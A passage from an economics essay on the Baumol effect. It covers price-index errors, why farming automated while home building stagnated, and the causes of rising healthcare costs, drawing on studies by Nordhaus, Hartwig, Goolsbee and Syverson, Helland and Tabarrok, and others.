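Banking is the exception, because its measured productivity grew quickly, yet its prices rose faster than those of health and social work, where productivity hardly grew at all. The output of banks is very hard to measure, so this may be an error. Across Swiss industries, though, neither prices nor wages responded much to productivity, and Hartwig suspects that most of the gain went to profits. If so, an industry can cut its costs for years without passing much of the saving on to customers, which would be an important warning about AI. But the explanation is uncertain, because official data also show wages rising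 as a share of Swiss national income, which Hartwig finds puzzling.

### How a wrong price index can create the pattern

Statisticians rarely count the output of an industry directly. They usually take its sales and divide by a price index, so its productivity growth is:

productivity growth = growth in sales − growth in the price index − growth in inputs

The price index therefore affects both sides of Nordhaus's equation. Suppose an accounting firm's sales grow 5 percent a year and its inputs grow 2 percent. The official index shows fees rising 3 percent a year, but it does not account for an improvement in the service. For the same quality of service, the price rises only 1 percent a year.

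| | Price growth | Productivity growth |
|---|---|---|
| With the official index | 3% | 0% |
| With the true price | 1% | 2% |

If the price index for accounting overstates price growth by two percentage points, measured productivity growth is too low by the same amount, and accounting looks like one of Baumol's stagnant services in the official data. If such errors differ between industries, they produce a negative correlation between measured price growth and measured productivity growth, even when productivity has no effect on prices.

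A formula shows how serious this could be. Let β be the share of a true productivity gain that buyers receive, V the variance of true productivity growth across industries and E the variance of the errors in the price indexes. If the errors are unrelated to everything else, the estimated coefficient will be:

−(β × V + E) ÷ (V + E)

When the indexes are perfect, E is zero and the coefficient correctly equals −β. When the errors vary as much as true productivity growth does, the coefficient is −0.5 even if buyers receive nothing, and −0.6 if they receive a fifth of the gain. Larger errors push it closer to −1, which would suggest that buyers receive the whole gain. Errors in counting hours or machines push the coefficient towards zero, because they affect measured productivity but not prices.

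To address this, Nordhaus repeated all his estimates for his 28 well-measured industries. These are mostly in manufacturing, where statisticians can count output such as tonnes of steel, but they also include farming, mining, transport and telecommunications. If mistakes in the indexes caused the correlation, it should be much weaker in this group. His average coefficient includes the results for these industries, and it would probably not be so close to −1 if their correlation were much weaker.

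Hartwig's studies allow a more direct check. In Japan, the whole-period coefficient is −0.84 for the well-measured industries and −0.85 for all industries, so better measurement makes almost no difference. Over shorter periods, the relationship is stronger in the well-measured group (−0.73, compared with −0.64 for all industries). The Swiss results are less clear, because the relationship in the well-measured group is stronger over the whole period but weaker in the yearly data.

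The pattern therefore seems real for farms and factories. But the well-measured group leaves out construction, healthcare and education, the industries where people most want to know whether slow productivity growth explains high prices. We can't separate slow progress from poor measurement in these three by comparing industries. The studies of quality-adjusted medical prices suggest that healthcare, at least, is less stagnant than it looks in official data.

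### Which traits predict a falling price

Productivity growth is the best-tested predictor of a falling relative price, but it is not much help in forecasting because nobody knows an industry's future productivity growth. Knowing which traits of an industry lead to productivity growth would be more useful.

The most obvious reason that prices and productivity differ across industries is that machines can do more of the work in some than in others. *Robots at work* (Graetz and Michaels, 2018) tests this with data on industrial robots in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. It estimates that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, raised total factor productivity and lowered output prices. Industries that are doing well for other reasons may also buy more robots, so the paper uses differences in how suitable each industry's tasks were for robots to try to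 isolate the robots' effect.

The comparison across industries is the closest thing to a direct test of whether automation lowers prices, but it covers only 14 industries. *How much do robots affect jobs and productivity?* (Graetz and Michaels, 2015) describes these as mainly in manufacturing, with agriculture and utilities added. *Robots at Work?* (Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner, 2021) shows that the estimates depend heavily on which industries are in the sample, and argues for using only manufacturing and mining. The comparison supports the claim that robots lower the prices of factory goods, but it doesn't test whether software will lower the price of a doctor's visit.

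A standard product probably helps too, as Baumol argued by comparing car manufacturing with car repair. But none of these researchers measured how standard an industry's output is, so the evidence for this comes only from examples.

The evidence on international trade is nearly as limited. Hennessy and colleagues found that labour productivity grew faster in sectors that trade internationally than in those that don't, particularly after 2010. They did not test whether trade lowered prices, and their traded group includes real estate and hotels, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. Trade can also lower prices without automation, when production moves to a country with lower wages. A fall in the price of a traded good, such as clothing, is therefore weaker evidence of what machines can do than a similar fall for something that people have to produce locally.

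Economists have tested the effect of competition only crudely, using the market share of the four largest firms. Competition may matter more than this measure suggests. American air fares fell mainly after the government deregulated airlines in the late 1970s, and the Swiss results are what one would expect if many firms could keep their cost savings instead of lowering prices.

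## How farming was automated and house building was not

American farm output per worker rose about 16-fold between 1948 and 2017, while output per construction worker was lower in 2020 than in 1950. Farmers and builders both work outdoors on land that varies from site to site, and both could buy engines, power tools and computers. Comparisons across industries mostly leave out construction, so the best evidence on why the two diverged comes from how people grew crops and built houses. Part of the farm gain came from higher yields rather than machines, and home builders also improved quickly for about 35 years, then stopped.

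### Corn and wheat by the hour

In 1850 an American farmer needed about 80 hours to produce 100 bushels of corn, using a walking plough and planting by hand. According to the Illinois State Museum's *Mechanization of Farming*, this fell to about 40 hours by 1890, when farmers had ploughs that cut two furrows at once and planters that sowed two rows. By 1930, with trucks and combines (machines that cut and thresh grain in one pass), it took about 20 hours. Farm Equipment's *Productivity of Agriculture Has Continuously Improved* (2014) gives 3.33 hours for 1975. The same amount of wheat took 40 to 50 hours in 1890, according to Oppold's *American Agriculture History Minute* (2025).

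| Crop and year | Hours per 100 bushels | Acres per 100 bushels | Hours per acre | Bushels per acre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn, 1850 | 80 | 2.5 | 32 | 40 |
| Corn, 1890 | 40 | 2.5 | 16 | 40 |
| Corn, 1930 | 20 | 2.5 | 8 | 40 |
| Corn, 1975 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 3 | 89 |
| Wheat, 1890 | 45 | 5 | 9 | 20 |
| Wheat, 1955 | 6.5 | 4 | 1.6 | 25 |
| Wheat, 1965 | 5 | 3 | 1.7 | 33 |
| Wheat, 1975 | 3.75 | 3 | 1.25 | 33 |

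These round numbers probably describe well-equipped farms on good land. *Gains in Productivity of Farm Labor*, a Department of Agriculture bulletin by Hecht and Barton, estimates national averages. Before the First World War, an acre of corn took about 35 hours of labor and yielded 26 bushels. That is 135 hours per 100 bushels, more than three times the table's figure for 1890. By the late 1940s the average was still almost 70 hours. Much of the national progress therefore came from ordinary farms catching up with the best ones.

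The tractor took decades to spread. Ford's cheap Fordson went from about 6,000 tractors a year in 1918 to 99,000 in 1926, according to *What steam power and generative AI have in common*, but manufacturers did not settle on a standard design until the late 1930s, and American tractor production peaked only around 1950. Between 1930 and 1960 farming's share of US jobs fell from 20 percent to 6 percent.

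Some crops were also much easier to mechanise than others. Hecht and Barton found that farmers produced more than three times as much wheat per hour in 1948 as in 1910, and more than twice as much corn, but only 30 percent more hay. By the late 1940s wheat took 2.5 percent of the direct labour on crops and livestock but made up more than 9 percent of production, while cotton took 12 percent of the labour and made up 6 percent of production. Dairy cows took more hours than any crop.

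Many tractors now steer themselves by satellite, but growing grain already took little labour. In 1975, 100 bushels of corn took 3.33 hours of work, or two minutes a bushel. A tractor that needed no driver could have saved at most those two minutes, worth 67 cents at a wage of $20 an hour.

### Machines and higher yields

The hours of work needed to grow a bushel equal the hours spent on an acre divided by the bushels it yields. Machines mainly reduce the hours spent on each acre, and better seed, fertiliser and pest control mainly raise the yield.

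The table shows no rise in corn yields between 1850 and 1930, so machines account for the whole fall in hours in that period. (Oppold puts the land needed in 1930 at two acres instead of 2.5, which would mean higher yields explain a small part of the fall.) From 1930 to 1975, machines and higher yields contributed almost equally. The work per bushel would have fallen by 63 percent from fewer hours per acre alone, and by 55 percent from higher yields alone.

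Wheat farming relied more on machines. Between 1890 and 1955, hours per acre fell by more than 80 percent, while yields rose by only a quarter. Over the next ten years, hours per acre hardly changed, and higher yields explain all the further decline in labour per bushel. Farmers were using far more fertiliser by then. Farm Equipment reports that they bought an average of 22 million tons a year in the 1950s and 44 million in the 1970s.

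The two can't be completely separated. Hecht and Barton point out that a heavier crop takes longer to harvest, so hours per acre would have fallen further if yields had not risen. Tractors also increased the food supply in a way that neither number measures. Horses and mules had eaten a large part of what farms grew, and once tractors replaced them, farmers could use that feed and pasture to produce food for people.

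Until the late 1940s, US farms used most of their productivity gains to produce more food rather than to cut hours. Total hours of farm work fell only from 22.5 billion in 1910 to 19.5 billion in 1948, while production rose by almost half. Western Livestock Journal's *US labor productivity per hours worked has grown* (2022) gives Department of Agriculture estimates that hours fell by more than 80 percent between 1948 and 2017, while output nearly tripled.

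Crop prices fell much less than the labour needed to grow crops. The hours of work needed to grow a bushel of corn fell by 96 percent between 1850 and 1975, but real crop prices are only about three quarters below their 1920 peak. Farmers replaced their own labour with tractors, fuel and fertiliser, which they had to buy, and the work of making those things isn't counted in farm hours. Farmers also still had to pay for land.

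### How much of the gain came from automation

Jones and Tonetti also used their weak-links formula to estimate how much automation contributed to past productivity growth. They treat farming as a large set of tasks that either people or machines can do. Total factor productivity then grows as follows:

productivity growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × machines' lead

Machines' lead is how much faster machines improve at their tasks each year than people do at theirs. Baseline growth is people's own rate of improvement plus the growth from everything that raises productivity across all tasks.

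In this model, replacing a worker with a machine does not raise productivity at first, because a farmer switches as soon as the machine costs the same as the worker. Productivity rises later because newer machines keep getting better, whereas the worker's output would have stayed the same.

For farming from 1950 to 2021, the calculation has four steps.

1. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research, an AI tool that searches for sources and writes reports, to list the essential tasks and estimate what share of them machines did in each decade. It put the share at less than half in 1950. Machines then took over about 2 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.
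2. As machines take over tasks, workers concentrate on fewer of them, which makes labour more productive. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, this effect adds 2.0 ÷ (1 − 0.3), or about 2.9 points a year. The measured growth in labour's productivity, adjusted for its share of income, was 4.4 percent, so baseline growth was at most 1.5 percent.
3. Total factor productivity grew 3.3 percent a year, and capital received 57 percent of farm income on average. Machines' lead was therefore at least (3.3 − 1.5) ÷ 0.57, or about 3.2 points a year.
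4. They then imagined that machines kept improving after 1950 but never took over another task. The machines' tasks would have become so cheap that nearly all the money went to the work people still did. Capital's share of income in 2021 would have been at most 13 percent, instead of 66 percent, and further improvements in machines would hardly have mattered.

| | Farming | All private business |
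|---|---|---|
| Total factor productivity growth per year | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| Baseline growth, at most | 1.5% | −0.1% |
| Machines' lead, at least | 3.2 points | 3.6 points |
| Growth lost if automation had stopped in 1950, at least | 28% | 87% |

At 3.3 percent a year, farm productivity rose about tenfold between 1950 and 2021. With automation frozen, it would have risen at most about 5.5-fold. (These growth rates are high partly because Jones and Tonetti measure output as value added, which excludes purchases such as fertiliser and fuel.)

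Farming loses less than business as a whole in this exercise, partly because its capital share was higher at the start and its machines had a smaller lead. Its higher baseline also fits the history of yields, since better seed would raise productivity even if no machine took over a task. A farm frozen in 1950 also keeps its tractor and combine, and most of the fall in the hours needed to grow wheat came before 1955. The 28 percent therefore leaves out much of what machines did for farming over the century.

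Both percentages are lower bounds only under certain assumptions, one of which is that farmers and firms tended to automate tasks with above-average labour costs. This seems reasonable, since automating those tasks saves the most, but Jones and Tonetti have not tested it. The estimates also depend on the elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.1, the loss in farming is at least 22 percent. An earlier draft of their paper used 0.5 and put the loss at 39 percent for farming and 134 percent for private business. The 134 percent figure implies that business productivity would have fallen without further automation.

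ChatGPT's estimates are the weakest part, and Jones and Tonetti themselves call this measurement "heroic". If machines took over tasks only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, machines' lead in farming would drop from 3.2 points to 0.7, and by the same formula the loss would be no more than about 6 percent of growth. The accounting explains well how automation raises productivity, by moving work to machines, which keep improving, but the 28 percent is much less certain than "at least" implies.

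### Home building before and after 1970

*Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?* (D’Amico, Glaeser and colleagues, 2023) found that houses are not simply harder to automate than wheat. It counted the homes built per construction worker back to 1900. The number was flat until the mid-1930s, rose steeply until about 1970, often faster than the number of cars per car worker, and then fell.

After the Second World War, builders such as William Levitt put up thousands of similar houses on single sites, with each crew repeating the same task from house to house. This resembled an assembly line, except that the workers moved and the houses stayed still. But the gain did not last, and general contractors, the firms that manage the construction of whole buildings, started about as many homes per employee in 2022 (0.98) as in 1939 (0.96). Over roughly the same period, the number of cars made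 per car worker rose from about 5 to 25.

*The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2022) reports a similar reversal in the national accounts. Value added per worker grew faster in construction than in the whole economy during the 1950s and much of the 1960s, then fell about 40 percent between 1970 and 2020. Output per worker in manufacturing rose more than ninefold between 1950 and 2020.

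Builders' stock of capital grew 7.8-fold from 1950 to 2020, compared with 6.5-fold in the whole economy, and their capital per worker also rose slightly faster than elsewhere. A lack of equipment therefore does not explain why they fell behind. They invested far less than other industries in software and research, but their productivity was rising in the 1950s and 1960s, when they recorded no such investment.

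Other countries besides the United States have this problem. In 29 mostly rich countries, construction output per worker grew by an average of 0.4 percent a year between 1996 and 2019, compared with 1.6 percent for their whole economies. Construction output per worker fell in 16 of the 29.

### Could the decline be an error?

Official figures for construction productivity depend heavily on a price index, as do those for other industries whose output is hard to count. From 1970 to 2020, the index for construction rose 5.5 percent a year, while the index for the whole economy rose 3.4 percent. When Goolsbee and Syverson divide builders' revenue by the general index instead, construction productivity grows almost as fast as productivity in the rest of the economy. So either building became much less efficient, or the construction index wrongly includes improvements in quality as price increases.

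Goolsbee and Syverson looked for other reasons construction prices might have risen so much. Construction wages grew only 0.14 points a year faster than wages in general, the prices of materials and other purchases rose about as fast as prices across the economy, and profit margins hardly changed. However, Potter (2025) reports that every construction cost index he examined has risen faster than general inflation since 1950, and most such indexes follow the prices of inputs like timber and labour. Rising input prices may therefore explain more of the increase than Goolsbee and Syverson suggest.

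Counting houses avoids the need for a price index. Builders of single-family homes completed 2.63 homes per employee a year in the early 1990s and 2.35 in the late 2010s. Homes got bigger, so Goolsbee and Syverson also measured floor area. The floor area built per employee rose about 0.5 percent a year, only a quarter of the growth in output per worker in the whole economy.

Measuring output by floor area still leaves out improvements to insulation, wiring and kitchens. Garcia and Molloy (2023), in *Reexamining Lackluster Productivity Growth in Construction*, estimated how much such improvements could matter. They priced the same house year after year, down to the type of roof and the kitchen counters, and its cost rose about as fast as the official index. Their other methods, which use quality ratings, energy efficiency and a statistical test for unrecorded improvements, suggest that the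 index for single-family homes could be off by up to 0.8 percentage points a year. Correcting this error would add at most half a point a year to productivity growth across all construction. Construction would still be far behind the other major industries, where productivity growth averaged at least 1 percent a year between 1987 and 2019.

Productivity in home building has probably grown very slowly at best since 1970, though it may not have fallen. This is puzzling because many of the individual jobs got faster. Garcia and Molloy cite a study by Goodrum, Haas and Glover of 200 construction activities, in which productivity rose by 31 percent on average between 1976 and 1998. Nail guns and similar tools clearly save time. Perhaps a house now needs more separate jobs, or crews spend more time waiting for each other and for permits, so doing each job faster doesn't finish the house much sooner.

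### Small firms and permission to build

D'Amico and colleagues argue that rules on land use stopped the progress of the post-war years by keeping projects small. A city is less likely to approve 500 houses than five, because a large project brings more objections from neighbours, so builders propose smaller projects. This keeps firms small too, because 100 sites with two houses each are harder for a manager to supervise than two sites with 100 each. A small firm has fewer houses over which to spread the cost of a new technology.

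A hypothetical machine costs $500,000, lasts five years and saves $5,000 on each house. Over the machine's life, a firm that builds 100 houses a year would save $2.5 million, but one that builds ten would save only $250,000, half the machine's price. Renting the machine would help, but someone would still have to move it and set it up at every small site.

This would also explain why manufacturing avoided the same problem, although it too is heavily regulated. Rules that make it expensive to start a company tend to leave fewer, larger firms that can still afford to invest, whereas rules that limit each project make firms smaller.

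Much of the evidence fits this explanation. Forty percent of the people who build new single-family homes work in firms with fewer than five employees, compared with 2 percent in manufacturing. The largest builders of the 1960s worked on sites of more than 5,000 acres, but half of the sites in a recent sample covered seven acres or less. The share of homes built in large projects has fallen by more than a third since the 1960s. After 1970, patents per employee rose in manufacturing but fell in construction.

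Builders also tend to be less productive where land-use rules are stricter. A difference in strictness about as large as that between Atlanta and San Francisco is associated with 5 percent less revenue per construction employee. Garcia and Molloy found that productivity fell most where housing rules were strict, and that, of the rules they examined, long waits for permits best predicted the decline. But strict cities differ from others in many ways, including how much empty land they have left. Even in the states with the best records, productivity in single-family building grew only about 1 percent a year, so strict local rules can't fully explain the slow growth.

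Home builders with 500 or more employees produce about four times as many homes per employee as those with fewer than 20. From this, D'Amico and colleagues estimate that residential builders would be about 60 percent more productive if their firms were as large as those in manufacturing. They assume that half of the link between size and productivity is causal, but nobody has measured that share. Some firms are large because they were already good at building, and large builders may also hand more work to subcontractors, whose workers don't count as their employees. A 60 percent gain would still be small compared with the roughly tenfold rise in manufacturing output per worker since 1939.

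Cheaper construction would have a limited effect on house prices. D'Amico and colleagues report that the real cost of building a plain 1,800-square-foot house rose 18 percent between 1985 and 2021, but they note that construction costs explain only a small part of the difference in home prices between places. If cities approved larger projects, the extra homes could lower prices more than the cheaper construction would.

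### Houses from factories

If large firms and repetition help, building houses in a factory should help even more. The US government tried to encourage this around 1969 with Operation Breakthrough. Potter calls the programme a failure in a history that D'Amico and colleagues cite. Builders now buy more parts ready-made. The people who make those parts work in manufacturing, so the number of homes per construction worker should have risen, but it did not.

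The accounts of the whole industry also show little sign of work moving into factories. A builder who buys finished walls instead of timber spends more on purchases and less on wages. Yet purchases fell from 60.5 percent of construction revenue in the early 1950s to 48.9 percent in the late 2010s, as Goolsbee and Syverson found. (Purchases include the services of specialist subcontractors, so part of this may come from firms using fewer of them.)

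Manufactured homes, often called mobile homes, are the main American exception. They leave the factory nearly complete and sell for much less per square foot than houses built on site. Part of the difference comes from simpler designs, and the price usually excludes land. Many owners rent their plot, so the savings from factory building do not protect them from rent increases.

Factory construction can save only a limited share of the price of an ordinary house, because much of that price pays for land and work done on the site. Suppose a house sells for $400,000, of which $150,000 is land and $250,000 is construction. A factory could take over $100,000 of the construction, while the foundations, pipes, connections and finishing would still be done on site. If the factory does its part for 30 percent less but delivery and cranes add $10,000, the builder saves $20,000, or 5 percent of the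 price. The builder also has to keep the factory busy through housing slumps, whereas a firm that relies on subcontractors can stop hiring them. Where land is scarce, the $20,000 may go to the landowner.

### Robots on farms and building sites

Robots now milk cows, kill individual weeds and spray only the plants that need it, and companies are developing others to pick fruit. On building sites there are machines that lay bricks and large printers that build walls from layers of concrete. Most of the farm robots are for work that the tractor and the combine left to people. In the late 1940s dairy cows took 16.5 percent of American farm labour, and fruit and nuts took 28 percent of farm labour in the Pacific states. A combine can cut every stalk in its path, but a fruit picker has to find each ripe piece among the leaves and remove it without bruising it.

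A robot can save a lot of work and still have little effect on the price in the shop. In a hypothetical case, if picking makes up 30 percent of a fruit grower's costs and a robot halves that, after allowing for its own cost, the grower's total costs fall by 15 percent. If growers receive a third of the retail price and pass on the whole saving, shoppers pay 5 percent less. Targeted spraying saves mainly on chemicals rather than wages, so a count of hours saved would leave out most of its benefit. Its effect on retail prices is also limited, because shops and processors receive part of what shoppers pay.

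Printed walls have a similar problem. If walls make up 10 percent of the $250,000 construction cost in the earlier example, and a printer makes them for 30 percent less, the builder saves $7,500, or about 2 percent of the price of the house. Other crews still have to install the roof, wiring, plumbing and windows. A printer may finish the walls in two days, as its maker claims, without making the house much cheaper.

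National figures show no sign that savings from these robots have reached buyers. Official construction productivity continued to fall between 2019 and 2023, by about 0.3 percent a year according to Garcia and Molloy, and food has not become cheaper in real terms this century. These figures can't rule out large savings on particular farms or building sites, because a robot that few firms use would hardly affect them. They are better evidence about satellite guidance, which has been on sale for much longer. Real crop prices have shown no downward trend since about 1991.

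## Studies of why healthcare costs rose

Higher pay for skilled staff, new treatments, rising incomes and wider insurance each seem to account for a substantial part of the growth in healthcare costs. These causes reinforce each other, so the share a study gives to each depends on how it divides their combined effect. Weak competition, paperwork and licensing explain less of the growth, but they help explain why Americans pay so much more than people elsewhere. Removing a cause of the high American level of costs would lower the bill once, but it wouldn't slow every later increase the way removing a cause of growth would.

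### Growth in many countries, a high level in one

Helland and Tabarrok report that US health spending per person rose almost ninefold between 1960 and 2016, from $1,185 to $10,363 in 2016 dollars. Over the same period, it rose by about 2.4 percent for every 1 percent rise in GDP per person. At that rate, spending per person rises 5.3-fold when GDP per person doubles.

Switzerland has a very different system, in which everyone must buy insurance from non-profit companies, but its record is almost the same. *Determinants of Healthcare Expenditure* (Lerch, Colombier and Brändle, 2025) shows that Swiss GDP per person roughly doubled between 1960 and 2022, while real health spending per person more than quintupled. American law and American insurers can't explain this growth.

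Health spending rose across rich countries, but it rose more in the United States. Between 1980 and 2008, spending as a share of GDP grew by 7 percentage points in the United States and by 2.6 points in other rich countries, according to figures in *Is This Time Different?* (Chandra, Holmes and Skinner, 2013).

In *It's the Prices, Stupid* (2003), Gerard Anderson and colleagues argued that Americans spent more on healthcare than people in other rich countries because they paid more for each doctor's visit and hospital stay, not because they had more of them. Pozen and Cutler (2010), in *Medical Spending Differences in the United States and Canada*, found that Americans spent $1,589 more per person than Canadians on doctors and hospitals in 2002. Administration accounted for 39 percent of the difference, higher incomes for medical staff for 31 percent, and more intensive treatment for 14 percent.

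Helland and Tabarrok point out that the extra American spending, about $3,000 more per person than in other developed countries by their estimate, could still be worthwhile. If a year of life is worth $200,000, each year's extra spending only has to add five or six days to each person's life. That is a small gain, but it is hard to show that the spending achieves it, because Americans die younger than people in most other rich countries.

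### The pay of doctors and nurses

Helland and Tabarrok explain the growth by the rising pay and numbers of doctors and nurses. Doctors' average real income tripled between 1960 and 2016, and the number of doctors per person more than doubled, so the cost of doctors per person rose about sixfold. Nurses' incomes also tripled, and their numbers more than doubled. They attribute the higher pay to the Baumol effect, in particular to the rising price of educated workers, whom other industries also want.

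Their own income data suggest that this is only part of the story:

| Group | Average real income in 2016 (1960 = 100) |
|---|---|
| Barbers and bus drivers | about 100 |
| All workers | about 150 |
| Dentists, pharmacists, lawyers and vets | about 200 |
| Doctors and nurses | about 300 |

If doctors' pay had merely kept up with average pay, as in Baumol's original model, it would have risen by half. The growing reward for education could explain a rise to about 200, the level that other highly trained professions reached. The step from 200 to 300 needs a cause specific to medicine, such as limits on the number of doctors or patients whose insurers pay the bill. (Some of it may not be higher pay for the same work at all, since the figures are yearly incomes and would also rise if nurses worked longer hours or trained for longer.)

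The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, reviewing the book in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, found the argument fairly convincing but doubted the pay figures. Some other sources show doctors' real incomes rising by about 50 percent, while others show hardly any increase, and doctors tend to think the profession used to pay better. He noted that doctors' pay makes up only about 20 percent of health spending.

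The second, stronger objection is that doctors directly account for less than a fifth of the growth in health spending, whichever estimate of their pay is right. If they received 20 percent of the $10,363 spent per person in 2016, that was about $2,070. If their cost rose sixfold from $345 in 1960, the increase of about $1,730 is 19 percent of the total increase in health spending. If their pay rose by only 50 percent, so that their cost tripled, the figure is 15 percent. The dispute over doctors' incomes therefore matters less than it seems to. Nurses, technicians and other staff would add a good deal to this share, but nobody in the dispute has calculated it for the whole workforce.

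As a further check, Helland and Tabarrok note that if health spending had risen in proportion to doctors' costs, it would have risen almost as much as it did. Alexander replies that many costs rose at similar rates, so almost any of them could have been used to predict the total. He is right that a good fit of this kind is weak evidence about causes.

### Tests of the Baumol effect on health spending

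Economists have also looked for the Baumol effect in national spending data. The best-known test comes from a 2008 paper by Hartwig, who made the comparisons of Swiss and Japanese industries. Prices and productivity in healthcare are hard to measure, so he avoided them and compared health spending with wages and productivity in the whole economy:

growth in health spending = constant + a × growth in GDP + b × (growth in wages − growth in productivity)

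The last term, the amount by which wages outrun productivity, is meant to capture the Baumol effect. Hartwig found a clearly positive b in 19 rich countries. *Baumol's Cost Disease in Acute vs. Long-term Care* (Celebi, Hartwig and Sandqvist, 2024) repeated the test on 23 countries from 1971 to 2019 and estimated b at between 0.65 and 0.80. The paper responds to critics who accept the Baumol effect in nursing homes but not in hospitals full of advanced equipment. It found the relationship in both acute and long-term care, though it was stronger in long-term care.

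*Does the U.S. health care sector suffer from Baumol's cost disease?* (Bates and Santerre, 2013) found the same pattern in the 50 American states between 1980 and 2009. Helland and Tabarrok cite this as evidence that the Baumol effect usually matters more than income, but Celebi and colleagues call the effect Bates and Santerre measured relatively minor. The difference comes from economist Carsten Colombier's correction to the wage variable, which shrinks the estimated effect about tenfold.

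Atanda and Reed (2020), in *Not Evidence for Baumol's Cost Disease*, reproduced Hartwig's results but concluded that he had tested the wrong hypothesis. They tested what they consider the right one on the same data and strongly rejected the Baumol explanation. Atanda, Menclova and Reed (2018), in *Is Health Care Infected by Baumol's Cost Disease?*, used a different model and found little support for the explanation in 28 countries or in 14 groups of American industries. Much of the apparent evidence disappeared once they accounted for the way two series that both trend upwards will look related even if they are not.

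There is reason to distrust the test, because its variable would always be zero in Baumol's own model. After adjusting for inflation, wage growth minus productivity growth equals the growth of wages as a share of national income, as Celebi and colleagues acknowledge. Labour is the only cost in Baumol's model, so wages are always 100 percent of income and their share never grows, however quickly healthcare gets more expensive. A positive b may therefore reflect something else, such as recessions, when wages and health budgets both fall more slowly than output.

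In the Dutch study *Rising health spending, new medical technology and the Baumol effect*, Pomp and Vujić (2008) report that an extra 1 percent of productivity growth in the whole economy goes with about 0.5 percent more real health spending. Using productivity itself avoids Hartwig's problem, but higher productivity also makes people richer, and richer people may want more care. On the whole, these studies add little to the more direct evidence that services with slow productivity growth tend to rise in price.

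### New treatments as what is left over

Many health economists attribute most of the rise in healthcare costs to new technology. The standard argument comes from Newhouse (1992). *Medical Care Costs* estimated how much of half a century of growth in American health spending familiar causes could explain, including ageing, wider insurance and higher incomes. Together they explained well under half, and Newhouse attributed most of the rest to new medical capabilities.

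A rough calculation for 1960 to 2016 illustrates the method and its fragility. Health spending per person rose 8.7-fold, while real income per person about tripled. This example assumes that ageing raised spending by 15 percent and wider insurance raised it by 50 percent. The effect of income depends on the income elasticity of health spending, the percentage by which spending rises when income rises by 1 percent.

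| Cause | Income elasticity of 0.3 | Income elasticity of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ageing | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| Wider insurance | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Income tripled | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| Residual | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| Total (the causes multiplied together) | 8.7 | 8.7 |

The residual makes up about 60 percent of the growth rate if the income elasticity of health spending is low, and 24 percent if it is high. Comparisons of individual households usually give low elasticities, because insured people get similar care whatever they earn. Comparisons of whole countries give elasticities of around 1 or more, because richer countries build more hospitals and insure more treatments.

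Newhouse later lowered his estimate. In *Income, Insurance, and Technology* (2009), he, Sheila Smith and Mark Freeland attributed 27 to 48 percent of the growth in health spending since 1960 to technology. They attributed 29 to 43 percent to rising income, mostly because governments and employers in a richer country pay for more generous care.

The residual also contains anything else the list leaves out, such as the rise in the real price of medical care. A study that doesn't subtract this rise will count the Baumol effect as technology. The doctoral dissertation *Baumol's disease and health care inflation* tried to separate the two by holding individual procedures fixed, and found little evidence that technology was the main reason medical prices rose. That fits the idea that technology mostly increases the amount of care, while wages increase the price of each unit.

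Helland and Tabarrok find it peculiar that technology should raise costs in healthcare when it lowers them almost everywhere else. They note that antibiotics cost little more than bloodletting and that scanners get cheaper over time. But a factory robot usually makes a product that the factory already made, whereas a scanner performs a test that nobody could perform before, and it needs a technician to run it and a doctor to read the image. The Show-Me Institute's *Baumol and Health Care Costs* quotes Baumol making a similar point, "You haven't saved labor," about surgical robots, which work under a surgeon's constant supervision.

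Even when a treatment gets cheaper, doctors may give it to so many more people that total spending rises, as happened with angioplasty for heart attacks. Newhouse did not consider all the added spending wasteful. He argued that rising spending may do less harm than public debate suggests, and that some attempts to contain costs could leave insured people worse off.

### Rising incomes and the value of a longer life

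Robert Hall and Charles Jones went further in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (2007), arguing that a society *should* spend a growing share of its income on health as it gets richer. In their simplest model, people choose how to divide their income between health spending, h, which lengthens life, and everything else, c, which makes each year more pleasant. They want the highest product of the two:

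lifetime wellbeing = years of life × wellbeing per year

At the best division, moving one more dollar from c to h would gain exactly as much as it lost. This gives a simple rule:

h ÷ c = (percent more life from 1% more h) ÷ (percent more wellbeing per year from 1% more c)

Suppose that 1 percent more health spending lengthens life by 0.05 percent, and that 1 percent more spending on everything else raises yearly wellbeing by 0.5 percent. The first effect is a tenth of the second, so people should spend a tenth as much on health as on everything else, or about 9 percent of their income. When they are richer, another 1 percent of spending on everything else might raise their wellbeing by only 0.2 percent, because they already have most of what they want. If health spending is as effective as before, they should then spend a quarter as much on health as on everything else, or 20 percent of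 their income. Hall and Jones estimated that a share of 30 percent or more by 2050 could be reasonable for Americans.

Helland and Tabarrok raise two objections. This model explains why people buy more care as they get richer, but not why the price of care rose. They also cite a test by Daron Acemoglu, Amy Finkelstein and Matthew Notowidigdo that used changes in the oil price. When oil gets more expensive, incomes rise in oil-producing parts of the United States for reasons unrelated to health. Hospital spending there rose by about 0.7% for each 1% rise in income, so higher income alone would make health's share of GDP fall slightly.

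This is good evidence about what people do when their own region gets richer. But an oil boom in Texas doesn't lead drug companies to develop more medicines or make Congress expand Medicare, while growth across a whole country might do both. Lerch and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.9 to 1.3 for Switzerland as a whole and attribute about half of the growth in spending to income. They say they can't separate the effect of higher demand from that of medical progress, because both rose with GDP. The regional and national estimates could therefore both be right.

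Ageing had a smaller effect, although politicians often blame it. The number of Swiss people aged 65 or over for every 100 of working age rose from about 20 to almost 33, but Lerch and colleagues attribute only about 15 percent of the growth in healthcare costs to this. They expect ageing to matter more as the baby boomers get older.

### What insurance does to spending

The best evidence on how insurance affects spending comes from an experiment that the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran between 1974 and 1982. It randomly assigned several thousand Americans to insurance plans. Some got free care, and others paid up to 95 percent of their bills, with a yearly limit on the total. Total spending on care was roughly 30 percent lower for people who paid most of their bills than for those with free care. On average their health was about the same, though some poorer people with health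 problems did better with free care.

Random assignment makes this finding unusually reliable, but the effect is too small to explain the growth in spending by itself. Moving everyone from the least generous plan to free care would raise spending once, by a little over 40 percent, while American spending rose almost ninefold.

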